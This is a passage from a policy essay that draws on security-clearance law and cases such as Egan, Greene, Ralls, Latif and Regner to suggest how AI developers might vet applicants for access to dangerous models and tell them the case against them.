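All federal agencies use the same criteria, set out in SEAD 4, a directive that the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent (2017). Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems.

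Each guideline explains the concern, lists conditions that could disqualify someone, and then lists conditions that could mitigate the problem. For example:

| Guideline | What could disqualify | What could mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial considerations | A history of unpaid debts | Illness, divorce, job loss or identity theft caused the debts, and the person acted responsibly |
| Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom someone could apply pressure | The relationship and the country make a conflict of loyalties unlikely |
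| Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving | The person admits the problem and has a clear record of drinking less or not at all |
| Personal conduct | Deliberately leaving facts off the form | The person corrected the form promptly, before anyone raised the matter |

Applicants can mitigate adverse information without disproving it. Someone who ran up $40,000 in debt after losing a job can admit the debt and mitigate it by showing that the cause was outside their control and that they are dealing with it. This gives honest people with imperfect records a reason to be candid, and they know which documents to bring.

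The adjudicator then considers the person as a whole. SEAD 4 lists nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, whether they took part willingly, why they did it, whether they have changed and how likely they are to do it again. One serious concern can be enough for a refusal, and so can several small ones if they form a pattern of poor judgement.

In practice, this approach has been more lenient toward people with psychological problems than the warning signs in some laboratory reliability programmes would suggest. Jones cites a DCSA fact sheet covering about 2.36 million adjudicative actions between 2012 and 2018. Almost 47,000 involved a psychological issue, but only 12 ended in denial or revocation for that reason alone. Another 380 ended that way because of a psychological issue combined with other concerns.

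SEAD 4 also limits the use of weak evidence. Adjudicators should consider "available, reliable information", and may not act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of a polygraph chart. Under the personal conduct guideline, a concern can be mitigated if the information was unsubstantiated or came from a source of questionable reliability. A developer could copy that condition almost unchanged.

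Most of the disqualifying conditions under foreign influence are facts about a person's life, such as a business abroad or a flatmate with foreign ties. But one is counterintelligence information, "whether classified or unclassified", indicating that the person's access may be an unacceptable risk. This condition describes a kind of evidence, so nobody can learn from it what to avoid or explain. Even the most detailed public list of grounds in American vetting therefore allows a secret report to decide a case.

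### What "any doubt" means

Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator may grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and must resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security. If adjudicators took "any doubt" literally, nobody could get a clearance, because there is always some chance that an applicant is a spy, just as the virologist with a clean file still had a 0.04% chance of being dangerous.

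Adjudicators clear most applicants, so they must not count every uncertainty as doubt. The rule on doubt seems mainly to assign the burden of proof. If an investigation turns up nothing specific, the applicant is cleared. If it turns up a foreign bank account, the applicant has to explain it, and is denied clearance if the adjudicator is still unsure.

Adjudicators have options between full clearance and refusal. They can approve someone with a warning about future conduct, or recommend an exception if specific measures can control the risk. According to Jones, DCSA uses conditional clearances for problems with money, alcohol, drugs, crime and sexual behaviour, a list that does not include foreign influence or personal conduct. It is easy to check that someone has agreed to a repayment plan or a course of treatment, but harder to design a condition that makes a dishonest person honest.

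### A contractor's path to a hearing

Suppose an adjudicator is inclined to refuse a clearance to an engineer at a defence company. The engineer receives a statement of reasons, which lists the allegations under each guideline, and must answer each allegation within 20 days. The engineer may also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). If the engineer doesn't ask for one, a judge decides from the written record.

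If there is no hearing, the government sends the engineer the file it will give the judge, and the engineer can add a written reply. Before a hearing, the two sides exchange the documents they plan to use. At the hearing, the engineer can bring a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and question the government's witnesses. Contractors have much of this protection because of *Greene v. McElroy*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision about an engineer who lost his clearance partly because of informants he never got to question.

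The government goes first, but it needs only "more than a scintilla" of evidence for a disputed allegation, according to Jones's *DOHA Hearings*. That is less than it would need to show that the allegation was probably true. The applicant then has to rebut or mitigate the allegation, and any remaining doubt counts against them. An applicant could therefore, in principle, be denied a clearance over an allegation that is more likely false than true. The hearing helps because the applicant at least knows the allegation and can challenge the evidence for it.

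The judge issues a written decision that addresses each allegation separately. The losing side can appeal to a board, which looks for legal and factual errors in the decision and takes no new evidence. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes both the judges' and the board's decisions, so later applicants can see how judges treated similar debts or arrests.

This process can take months. In one case Jones describes, DCSA sent a software engineer a statement of reasons in May 2025. She answered it and testified by video, and a judge denied her clearance in January 2026, 266 days after the statement. A government shutdown that furloughed every DOHA judge accounted for 43 of those days.

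Some people give up much earlier. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported some years ago that DOHA sent statements of reasons in about 4% of its cases, and that about 10% of the people who got one never replied and so lost automatically. Some presumably had no defence, but others may have found another job or been unable to pay a lawyer.

### Thomas Egan's three allegations

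Government employees have often had fewer procedural protections than contractors. According to ClearanceJobs' *What is DOHA?* (2013), DOHA judges decided the contractor cases they heard, but when they heard a soldier's or civil servant's case, they could only make a recommendation to a separate appeals board, which made the final decision. The Defense Department has since reformed its appeals, and DCSA has announced a role in the new system, so the difference may now be smaller.

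Thomas Egan got no hearing on the reasons the Navy refused him a security clearance. In November 1981 the Navy hired him as a labourer at a base in Washington State that repaired Trident submarines, which carry nuclear weapons. While the Navy investigated him, he did limited work and was not allowed to board the submarines. In February 1983 it wrote that it intended to refuse him a clearance. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) records the allegations and his answers. SEAD 4 came much later, but its mitigating conditions show how an adjudicator might weigh the same answers today.

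| Allegation | Egan's answer | How it might fare under SEAD 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon | He had paid his debt to society | Weak by itself, since a completed sentence doesn't show that he had changed; time and good work since then would help |
| Two earlier convictions for carrying a loaded gun, missing from his job application | He thought the form didn't ask about convictions more than seven years old | Potentially a full answer, because only a deliberate omission counts; the wording of the form would be important evidence |
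| Past drinking problems, with the last 28 days of a sentence spent in alcohol rehabilitation | Alcohol had not been a problem for three years | Probably his strongest answer, if he could show treatment and a lasting change |

Egan also sent favourable statements from his supervisors. Time and treatment could mitigate one allegation, and another depended on what he had understood, but he had not offered enough to answer the most serious one. A reasonable adjudicator could still have refused him, particularly for a job near nuclear missiles.

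The Navy's official concluded that Egan's response did not sufficiently explain, mitigate or refute the reasons for refusing him a clearance. That single conclusion covers all three allegations, so it doesn't show whether the official disbelieved Egan about the form or believed him and worried about the assault. The first person to hear his case at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees, said she could not tell whether the refusal was justified, because the Navy had neither listed its criteria nor shown that it had weighed the circumstances.

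Egan appealed to the Navy's own appeals board, but the Navy dismissed him in July 1983, before the board ruled. He could not do any job at the base without a clearance.

### What the Supreme Court put off limits

The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to three, that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not examine the Navy's reasons for refusing Egan a clearance when it reviewed his dismissal. The board could still check whether the Navy had really refused the clearance and followed the required procedure, and whether a transfer to a less sensitive job was feasible.

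The U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons. Nobody has a right to a clearance. The Constitution gives the President control over access to national secrets, and courts are reluctant to intrude unless Congress tells them to. Deciding whom to trust is a prediction, "an inexact science at best", and outsiders without expertise are poorly placed to second-guess it. The board also normally requires an agency to show that its case is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), which the Court thought conflicted with a standard under which clearance decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

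In hindsight, Justice Byron White's dissent is persuasive. He argued that Congress had set up two routes for dismissing people on security grounds and meant both to include a hearing on the reasons, but Egan was left without one under either. White also saw no threat to secrets, because the board could read classified documents in private and defer to the agency's expertise. The evidence against Egan consisted of public criminal records, a job application and his own statements, none of which appears to have been secret.

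The majority's point about expertise is still serious, because a reviewer who knows little about espionage may not see why a foreign contact matters. But that is a reason to choose a reviewer with the right knowledge, not to have no reviewer.

Officials have since relied on the case for much more than it decided. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed more than 180 court decisions interpreting it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, Fisher (2009) points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, yet officials and scholars cite it for broad and even unchecked presidential power. An AI company has no such constitutional power to cite when it refuses a customer.

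### How often the government says no

No reliable denial rate exists for security clearances. The *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, contains the last official figures that named individual agencies. The CIA denied 8.5% of initial cases, the National Security Agency 6.1%, the FBI 0.1% and the Defense Intelligence Agency 0.0%. The FBI may drop applicants earlier, when it checks whether they are suitable to employ, and it doesn't count that as denying a clearance. Its low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean it is more lenient than the CIA. A developer that persuades doubtful applicants to withdraw could similarly report a very low denial rate.

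Later Defense Department figures are also low but hard to compare. The department recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 closed cases in fiscal 2021, or about 0.2%, though many of those cases concerned other kinds of vetting. ClearanceJobs (2021) obtained figures through a records request that averaged about 5,657 a year between fiscal 2016 and 2019, but the two counts may cover different things.

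Even the officials who oversee security clearances work with unreliable data. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 191 of the 305 statistics it checked from seven agencies were inaccurate or incomplete. Jones notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions on contractors in one quarter, while its case records showed 142. The seven agencies were not a representative sample, but their reports cover more than 90% of clearance holders.

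Hearings offer a better view of contested cases. ClearanceJobs' *Top reasons for security clearance denial in 2021* (2022) counted 462 DOHA cases in 2021. Judges upheld 335 refusals and cleared the other 127 people (27%). Financial problems outnumbered all other issues combined.

That 27% shows that the first assessment of a file is often reversed once the applicant can answer and a different person decides, but it is not an error rate. Someone who pays off a debt between the statement of reasons and the hearing can win even though the original concern was sound. People who contest a refusal probably also have better cases than those who don't. And a judge who upholds a refusal under the doubt rule hasn't found that the applicant is dangerous, so some of the 335 may have been trustworthy.

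These statistics don't measure whether two adjudicators would decide the same file the same way. The whole-person test leaves them much room to differ, since it ends in what SEAD 4 calls an "overall common sense judgment". To measure this, an agency would have to give the same files to several adjudicators who didn't know each other's answers. AI developers could do this with little effort from the start, and should, because a refusal that depends on who read the file is weak evidence about the applicant.

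### Ames, Alexis and Teixeira

The best-known evidence on the accuracy of clearance decisions comes from people who should not have had access. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He betrayed Soviet citizens who were working for the United States, and several were executed. Colleagues knew that he drank heavily. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary and said the money came from his wife's family. The CIA began looking into his finances in 1989 but moved slowly, and he passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

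Aaron Alexis shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013, while working there as a contractor with a Secret clearance. Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out a car's tyres. He left the arrest off his clearance form. A fingerprint check revealed it, but the investigators didn't obtain the police report, and they wrote in their summary that he had deflated the tyres, without mentioning a gun. Six weeks before the killings, he told Rhode Island police that he was hearing voices. His employer briefly withdrew his access, then restored it without alerting the government.

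Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group until the spring of 2023. Members of his unit had caught him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022. In October they told him to stop digging into material he didn't need for his job. Air Force investigators later found that some of the people who knew about this had deliberately not reported the full details to security officials.

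In all three cases somebody already had the important information. Ames's colleagues had watched him spend, the Seattle police had a report that mentioned the gun, and Teixeira's supervisors had seen the notes. Bruce Ivins's psychiatrist also had important information about him. In Alexis's case, a phone call to the Seattle police might have helped. Judging his file more wisely would not have helped much, because the file said he had let the air out of some tyres and did not mention the gun.

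These cases are also a biased sample, because mistaken approvals are easier to see than mistaken refusals. When a cleared person leaks or kills, there is a trial, an inquiry and years of news coverage, though even a spy can stay hidden for nine years, as Ames did. A loyal person who is refused clearance never handles a secret, so they can't show that they would have kept it. The official who refused them never learns that the decision was a mistake, and the person refused may not know either.

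Officials notice this difference. One who approved the next Teixeira could face an inquiry, while one who refused a hundred harmless technicians would probably be thought careful. A system corrected only for its visible mistakes will therefore tend to get stricter, whether or not it should. *Government security clearances continue to drop, backlogs remain*, from the government watchdog group POGO, attributes a cut in the number of clearances partly to the Navy Yard shooting and Edward Snowden's leaks, both in 2013. No equivalent scandal about wrongly refused engineers created pressure to grant more.

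### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

Under the old system, investigators rechecked people only every few years, so a person could go bankrupt or be arrested in between without anyone noticing. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records on everyone enrolled, and staff review any alerts. DCSA stopped offering most of the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

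The change is incomplete. GAO's *Federal Workforce* reported in 2025 that, according to the government, everyone in a national security position was enrolled in continuous vetting. But the Performance Accountability Council acknowledged that only 54% of people in less sensitive positions of public trust were enrolled by mid-2026. The Council rated the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late. It now hopes to enrol the whole federal workforce by September 2028.

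More checking has meant more alerts. According to Czyz, the number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. With about 4.2 million people enrolled, the later figure works out to roughly one alert a year for every ten people, and very few of those alerts can involve spies. The backlog of investigations, which had been falling, grew again in the spring of 2026, partly because of follow-up work on alerts.

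DCSA has turned to automation to cope. An official told DiMolfetta (2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*) that the agency was trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" and then pass the results up to a person. That could work well for matching a court record to the right John Smith. It is riskier if the AI also judges whether an explanation sounds convincing, because the person reviewing the results may see only a summary.

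Slow follow-up also does harm. According to ClearanceJobs, defence companies have complained that alerts stay open with no reliable date for resolving them. The people concerned often keep working in trusted jobs, but an open alert can block them from moving to a new contract. Delay can therefore leave someone with access despite a serious alert, or hold up someone's career over a trivial one.

The government does track one number that developers should track too. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026) reports how many of DCSA's alerts contained something the agency had not already learned from the person or from someone else. A monitoring system that mostly repeats what people have already disclosed adds work without adding much safety.

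### What AI developers can borrow

The most useful thing to copy is the pairing of each concern with the facts that would answer it. Developers would not need all thirteen guidelines, because they mainly want to know whether the applicant would misuse a model. A few lines of such a policy might look like this:

| Concern | What could mitigate it |
|---|---|
| Another developer reported the applicant for writing ransomware | A client had authorised the work and confirms it |
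| A payment card linked to the applicant funded a banned account | The bank confirms that the card was stolen, or the laboratory shows that several people use it |
| The applicant did not mention an earlier ban | The applicant corrected the application before the developer raised it, or never received notice of the ban |
| A colleague says that the applicant plans an attack | Nobody can substantiate the claim, or the colleague has a grudge |

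Such a list would also help adjudicators, who would have to look for an innocent explanation before refusing access. They should record a finding on each concern, as DOHA judges do, so that the record shows whether a refusal was based on the ransomware or the missing ban. The developer can then grant access with conditions if only one limited concern remains.

Other parts of the system depend on powers that a company lacks. DCSA can spend 82 days on an investigation and send people to interview former neighbours, whereas Anthropic aims to answer its simplest cyber applications in two days. Without that fieldwork, a whole-person judgement can become an impression based on a CV, a video call and one bad report. Developers should therefore claim only to judge whether a particular project and a particular allegation make sense, because they seldom know enough to judge character.

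The clearance system also works partly because applicants fear going to prison if they lie. A person who lies to a developer risks a lost account and perhaps a lawsuit, which is unlikely to deter a criminal gang. Developers should therefore rely less than the government does on applicants' own statements, and more on documents that someone else can confirm.

A cleared worker also has an employer with a continuing duty to report problems, though the employers of Alexis and Teixeira failed in that duty. An independent security researcher has nobody in that role. But a developer has an advantage over the clearance system, because it can often watch the access being used. DCSA's automated checks may flag an engineer's missed mortgage payment, while a developer's monitoring can catch a request for a working attack on a hospital and sometimes block the answer.

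That makes the doubt rule a poor fit. SEAD 4 justifies strictness partly on the grounds that no amount of oversight can replace a trustworthy person, since someone who has read a secret can't be made to forget it. With a hosted model, supervision can prevent some of the harm, so a developer can accept more doubt. The rule is easier to justify for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a biology model whose single answer could be catastrophic. Even there, a stated threshold based on the harm of each kind of mistake would be more honest than "any doubt", which nobody applies literally.

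The rule would be especially dangerous alongside confidential reports. A government investigator can sometimes resolve an anonymous accusation by interviewing a dozen people. A developer usually can't, so the doubt would remain and the applicant would be denied access.

Applicants can also mitigate adverse information only if they know what it is. Egan could explain the missing convictions because the Navy had told him they were missing.

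## Telling applicants the case against them without exposing the source

The Navy could tell Egan about the convictions he hadn't disclosed because they were in public court records. A developer with a confidential report from another AI company has a harder problem, because explaining its decision might reveal how that company catches attackers or who informed on the applicant. The developer has to decide whether to give an explanation and, if so, how much it can safely say.

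### The case for and against giving reasons

The main argument for giving reasons is that they let applicants correct mistakes. In the payment card example, about 45 of the 50 honest applicants with such a report could have cleared themselves if someone had asked about the card. Applicants may also depend on access for their living. A penetration tester who can't use the tools that every competitor has may lose contracts, and clients who hear of the refusal may assume the tester did something seriously wrong.

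Developers can reply that nobody has a right to buy their product. They can also say that reasons teach attackers what to hide, and that notice can spoil an investigation. American courts weigh arguments like these with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It has three parts:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the current procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
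- what the safeguard would cost the government, including any harm to its work

Eldridge was a disabled worker whose benefits the government stopped after deciding that he had recovered. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court disagreed, because he could get back pay if he won later, the decision depended mostly on routine medical reports, and hearings for everyone would be expensive. But Eldridge was not arguing about whether he could know the case against him. Officials had already written to him with their reasons and let him reply, and the rules entitled him to a summary of the evidence and let a representative read the whole file.

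The reply about products concerns the first part of the test. Courts give people less protection when they ask for a favour. In *Jay v. Boyd* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court let immigration officials use undisclosed information to refuse a man's request to suspend his deportation, partly because of the "gratuitous nature of the relief". But the case also shows the weakness of the argument, since being allowed to stay presumably mattered a great deal to him, whether or not he had a right to it. A virologist has much less at stake, but may still lose a year's work. Winning an appeal wouldn't restore that time, whereas Eldridge could have recovered his benefits.

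On the second part, an explanation is worth more to the virologist than a hearing was to Eldridge. Doctors had examined Eldridge and reported on the question in dispute. The card report doesn't show who used the account or why, and the virologist may be the only person who knows where to look.

The other two replies concern the risk of giving reasons. A dangerous applicant already knows what they did, so if the developer mentions a banned account used for work on viruses, the applicant learns only that someone has connected them with it, which they might guess from an unexplained refusal. But if the developer mentions the card, the applicant will use a different one next time, and every company that matches cards will find them harder to catch.

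A police investigation can justify hiding the allegation as well as the method, but only until the police make an arrest or drop the case. A developer that keeps quiet at their request should ask for a date when it can raise the matter again.

For most reports, the developer should tell applicants the substance of the allegation before it decides. This is harder when the substance itself would reveal the source. Courts have dealt with such cases for decades, and although their rulings mostly bind governments rather than companies, the judges faced the same problem.

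### William Greene's unnamed friends

William Greene joined an engineering company near Washington as a draftsman in 1937 and became its general manager. His work included a flight simulator and a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. In 1951 a military board revoked his security clearances. The allegations against him, as listed in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), were that between 1943 and 1947 he had associated with Communists, visited Russian embassy officials and attended a dinner held by an alleged Communist front.

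At a hearing in January 1952, Greene explained that the suspicious people were friends of his former wife, whose politics he disliked. He had visited embassies to sell his company's products, and senior colleagues confirmed this. The government called no witnesses. The board cleared Greene for Secret work.

In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy overruled that decision without a hearing. Greene's company had to let him go, and he couldn't find another job as an aeronautical engineer. When he finally got a second hearing, officials read him remarks from unnamed people who described themselves as his old friends. One believed that his former wife, Jean, had influenced him with her "wild theories." Greene never learned who these people were. The officials judging him normally didn't know either, because they relied on an investigator's summary of each informant's remarks.

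The Supreme Court ruled for Greene. It wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person has a chance to show that it is untrue. The Court thought this especially important when the evidence comes from witnesses, who may misremember or act out of malice. But it held only that neither the President nor Congress had authorised a programme that could end people's careers on the word of secret informants. It did not decide whether the Constitution forbids using such informants.

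Greene could explain his visits to the embassy without knowing who had reported them, but he couldn't do much to answer an unnamed friend's impression of his politics. A developer can therefore withhold a source more safely when a report describes conduct than when it passes on an opinion. At least one informant, who may have been the friend who mentioned Jean's theories, had said he did not think Greene was a Communist. Anyone who summarises a report should include details like this that favour the applicant.

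### Making secrecy more expensive to use

President Eisenhower responded to the ruling with rules that still govern contractors' clearances. *Executive Order 10865* (Office of the Federal Register, 1960) requires the statement of reasons to be "as comprehensive and detailed as the national security permits" and normally lets applicants cross-examine witnesses against them. One exception is when the head of a department certifies that a witness is a confidential intelligence informant whose exposure would substantially harm the national interest.

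Officials who use an exception must also give the applicant a summary of the statement, as detailed as security permits, and take into account that the applicant could not question the witness. Only the head of the department may then refuse the clearance, after personally reviewing the case.

That last condition is worth copying because staff are less likely to label a report secret out of habit when doing so creates work for their boss. An AI company could require a senior executive outside the vetting team to read the full report and sign any refusal that relies on undisclosed evidence.

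The order also lets the head of a department refuse access without any of the normal procedures if they decide that those procedures can't be used consistently with national security. That decision is conclusive, and the power to make it can't be delegated. A developer that gives itself a similar exception should count how often it uses it.

Not everyone who loses access gets this much protection. Rachel Brawner was a short-order cook at a cafeteria inside a naval gun factory. The commander withdrew her pass on the grounds that she did not meet security requirements, without giving her details or a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his decision 5–4 in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), two years after Greene's victory. The majority reasoned that she could still work as a cook almost anywhere else, while Greene had lost his profession.

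A tester refused by one AI company may be in Brawner's position, because other companies have similar models. If the companies share the report and all refuse the tester, the tester's position becomes more like Greene's. The company that sent the original warning may not know this has happened.

### Wind farms and the no-fly list

In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon. CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign purchases, decided that this one threatened national security. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects, though Ralls had not seen the evidence against it.

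In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process because it hadn't let the company see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), no appeals court had previously required the government to share evidence from a foreign investment review.

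The ruling was narrow. JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* explains that the government could still withhold anything classified, and that Ralls had a property interest because it had completed the purchase before the review began. Most foreign buyers ask for approval first, so they might not get the same protection.

The government then gave Ralls a large amount of unclassified evidence and withheld only parts of two documents, citing executive privilege, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. It had previously shown Ralls none of it, so evidently much of the earlier secrecy wasn't needed to protect secrets. A developer's file on an applicant may likewise contain one sensitive detail and many harmless ones, and the sensitive detail doesn't justify withholding the rest.

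The no-fly list was a more extreme case, because the government wouldn't even say who was on it. Airlines turned away Ayman Latif and twelve other Americans, who then used the official complaints process. According to Quimbee's *Latif v. Holder*, the letters they received neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list and didn't explain why they had been turned away. If one of them appealed, the government sent information to the person deciding the appeal but none to the traveller.

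The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* (2014) found in the travellers' favour because being unable to fly was a serious loss and the process gave them no meaningful way to correct a mistake. The judge left the government to design a better process. Midpage's *Latif v. Holder* gives two of the options, an unclassified summary of the reasons or disclosure to a lawyer with a security clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Mohamed v. Holder* (2015) also found the old process inadequate.

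The government then changed the procedure. American citizens and permanent residents whom an airline turns away can now find out whether they are on the no-fly list. If they are, they can ask for the specific ground and, where the government thinks it possible, an unclassified summary of the reasons. They can reply before an official makes the final decision. Seven of the thirteen travellers learned, after four years in court, that they weren't on the list.

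In 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon concluded that the new procedures "satisfy in principle most" of its requirements. A federal appeals court upheld them in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), though the remaining travellers had not received all the reasons or seen the underlying evidence. American law therefore lets the government give only a partial summary of its reasons, even when it bars someone from flying.

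In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that removing Yonas Fikre from the No Fly List did not end his lawsuit, because the government had not ruled out putting him back on for doing the same things again. Someone who regains access to an AI model without an explanation is in a similar position, since they don't know what to avoid.

### What a gist has to contain

European judges have been more precise about how much a person must know. After the attacks of September 2001, the British government detained, without charge, foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. They could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court whose judges saw all the evidence. The detainees saw only the "open" part, while a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer appointed to act on their behalf, also saw the "closed" part.

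Under the European Court of Human Rights' February 2009 judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate "effective instructions", but need not know the source or the details of the evidence. For example, if the government says that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, they can offer an alibi without learning who reported it. But if the open material consists only of general assertions, and the closed material decides the case, the procedure is unfair.

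The judges applied this test to nine detainees:

| What the government disclosed | Detainees | Could they answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purchases, documents and meetings, with dates and places | 5 | Yes |
| Evidence of raising or moving money, but nothing to connect it with terrorism | 2 | No |
| Membership of named extremist groups, with little detail | 2 | No |

The cases of the two men accused of raising money are the most instructive for developers. One knew that the government had found large sums moving through his bank account, but he could have admitted every payment without addressing the real dispute, which was where the money went. A gist can therefore include many specific facts and still leave out the one in dispute.

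A few months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the test in *AF (No 3)* and ruled in favour of three men under control orders, which could restrict where suspects lived and whom they met. Officials had told one of them that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before coming to Britain, and he could hardly reply except by denying it.

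The judges disagreed about why disclosure matters. One view is that nobody can know whether the accused has a good answer without hearing it. A judge in the court below had pointed out that lawyers often see seemingly conclusive evidence discredited by ten minutes of well-informed questioning. Lord Hoffmann, who thought the European ruling was wrong but felt bound to follow it, replied that evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced court is rarely refuted.

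Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, partly agreed with Hoffmann. He accepted that some secret evidence is so strong that no explanation could overcome it. Other evidence looks just as strong but rests on a misunderstanding the suspect could clear up, and he did not want to rely on judges to tell the two apart. He also worried that secret accusations cause resentment among suspects' families and friends and damage public confidence.

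Phillips has the better argument for AI developers. Hoffmann relied on experienced judges, helped by special advocates, to recognise the rare case in which disclosure would change the result. An adjudicator at an AI company may have a technical background rather than judicial experience, a long queue of applications, and nobody arguing for the applicant.

### Vetting cases where the courts accepted less

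Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer at Britain's Home Office. In 2006 police arrested his brother and cousin while investigating a suspected plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Nobody suggested that Tariq had been involved, but the Home Office suspended him and withdrew his security clearance. He sued for racial and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to defend itself with evidence that neither he nor his own lawyers could see.

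In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held, with one of its nine judges dissenting, that the government does not always have to give a claimant a gist of the secret evidence. The earlier rulings requiring a gist had protected people who faced detention or severe restrictions on their freedom, whereas Tariq was seeking compensation. He also had a special advocate and an independent tribunal that could examine all the evidence.

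The case of a Czech defence official named Regner went further. The country's security authority revoked his clearance on the basis of an intelligence report, and he lost his post. The authority did not tell him what the report contained or why it considered him a risk, and he had no special advocate. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found, by ten votes to seven, no violation of his right to a fair trial.

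The majority relied heavily on the Czech judges, who had the whole file that the security authority had used, could declassify documents, and could overturn the decision on grounds that Regner had not raised. The Czech judges had also found that disclosure might expose the intelligence service's methods and sources, or lead someone to put pressure on witnesses. The majority also noted that prosecutors had later charged Regner with participation in organised crime and with helping to influence public contracts illegally. They found it understandable that officials with such suspicions would act quickly without alerting him.

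Regner's best argument was that the judges hadn't seen everything, because they had the intelligence service's report but not the documents behind it. He warned that even an unbiased judge could be manipulated if nobody could check the report. The Czech government answered that reports had to be specific, describe the source in general terms and explain why the service believed the source. Developers receive similar summaries from each other, usually without any rule about what the summaries must contain.

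Even the majority thought the authorities should have given Regner at least a brief account of the accusations, so far as secrecy allowed. He could then have mounted a focused defence, and the courts would not have had to fill the gaps in it for him. Preziosi (2017) called the ruling controversial.

Two Lithuanian gun-licence cases are closer to the problem of dangerous AI. Two men lost their licences because the police had put them in a database of people who might endanger society. Lithuanian courts upheld this on the basis of a police file that neither man could see. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for both men. It took into account that being in the database affected their reputation, private life and job prospects, not only their access to guns. An applicant for a cyber model could make the same argument about a report that circulates among developers.

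Later rulings have mostly limited what governments can take from Regner's case. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the applicants in *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey*, which concerned a company that could not get a broadcasting licence because officials refused it security clearance. It found that the Turkish court had not assessed the merits of the refusal and had relied on documents that the applicants had not received even in summary form. In 2020 the European court ruled for two Pakistani students whom Romania had expelled as security risks without telling them what they were accused of. Romania's intelligence service had described the allegations in a press release, which made it hard to believe that disclosing them to the students would have been unsafe.

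The European Union's top court went further in 2022, in a case about a Syrian refugee in Hungary. It held that he must be able to learn at least the substance of the reasons for withdrawing his protection. It also held that the asylum authority could not be required to follow an unexplained opinion from the security services. Anthropic could adopt the same rule for its reviews with the US government, in case an official recommends a refusal and won't say why.

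### Why the stakes change the answer

Judges require the government to disclose more to people who lose more, because a mistake does them more harm and the government then needs a better reason to risk one. The European Court insisted that the detainees in Britain, who had lost their freedom, be given the gist of the case against them. Courts accepted less for Tariq and Regner, who lost security clearances. Brawner, who lost a pass to one building, got no explanation.

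Someone who loses access also has a stronger claim to a detailed explanation than someone who never had it, because they may have built a career or a project around it. In Regner's case, the European Court of Human Rights treated getting a government post as a privilege, but keeping one as something a person can defend in court. The outcome for Ralls likewise depended on its having already bought the wind farms.

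But this difference shouldn't be given too much weight, because a decision about a new applicant may be more likely to be wrong, even though the applicant has less to lose. An established firm that loses access can often show years of clean use, while a new applicant may have nothing to counter a bad report.

By these standards, an ordinary refusal of access to an AI model is at the less serious end, but that doesn't justify a developer in saying as little as the Czech authorities did unless it also offers independent review. The courts in Tariq's and Regner's cases accepted secrecy because independent judges could read the evidence and overturn the decision.

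### What special advocates can and can't do

Special advocates are meant to make up for what the accused person can't see. In SIAC, the advocate could read the closed evidence, question the government's witnesses and argue that particular documents should be disclosed. Persuading the judge to release one date or place may help the accused more than a brilliant closing speech given in secret.

The main weakness is the limit on contact. Once special advocates in SIAC had seen the closed evidence, they needed SIAC's permission to speak to the person they were acting for. The government feared that even an innocent question could reveal a secret. If an advocate asked whether someone had ever lent out a particular phone, the person would know that the government was interested in it.

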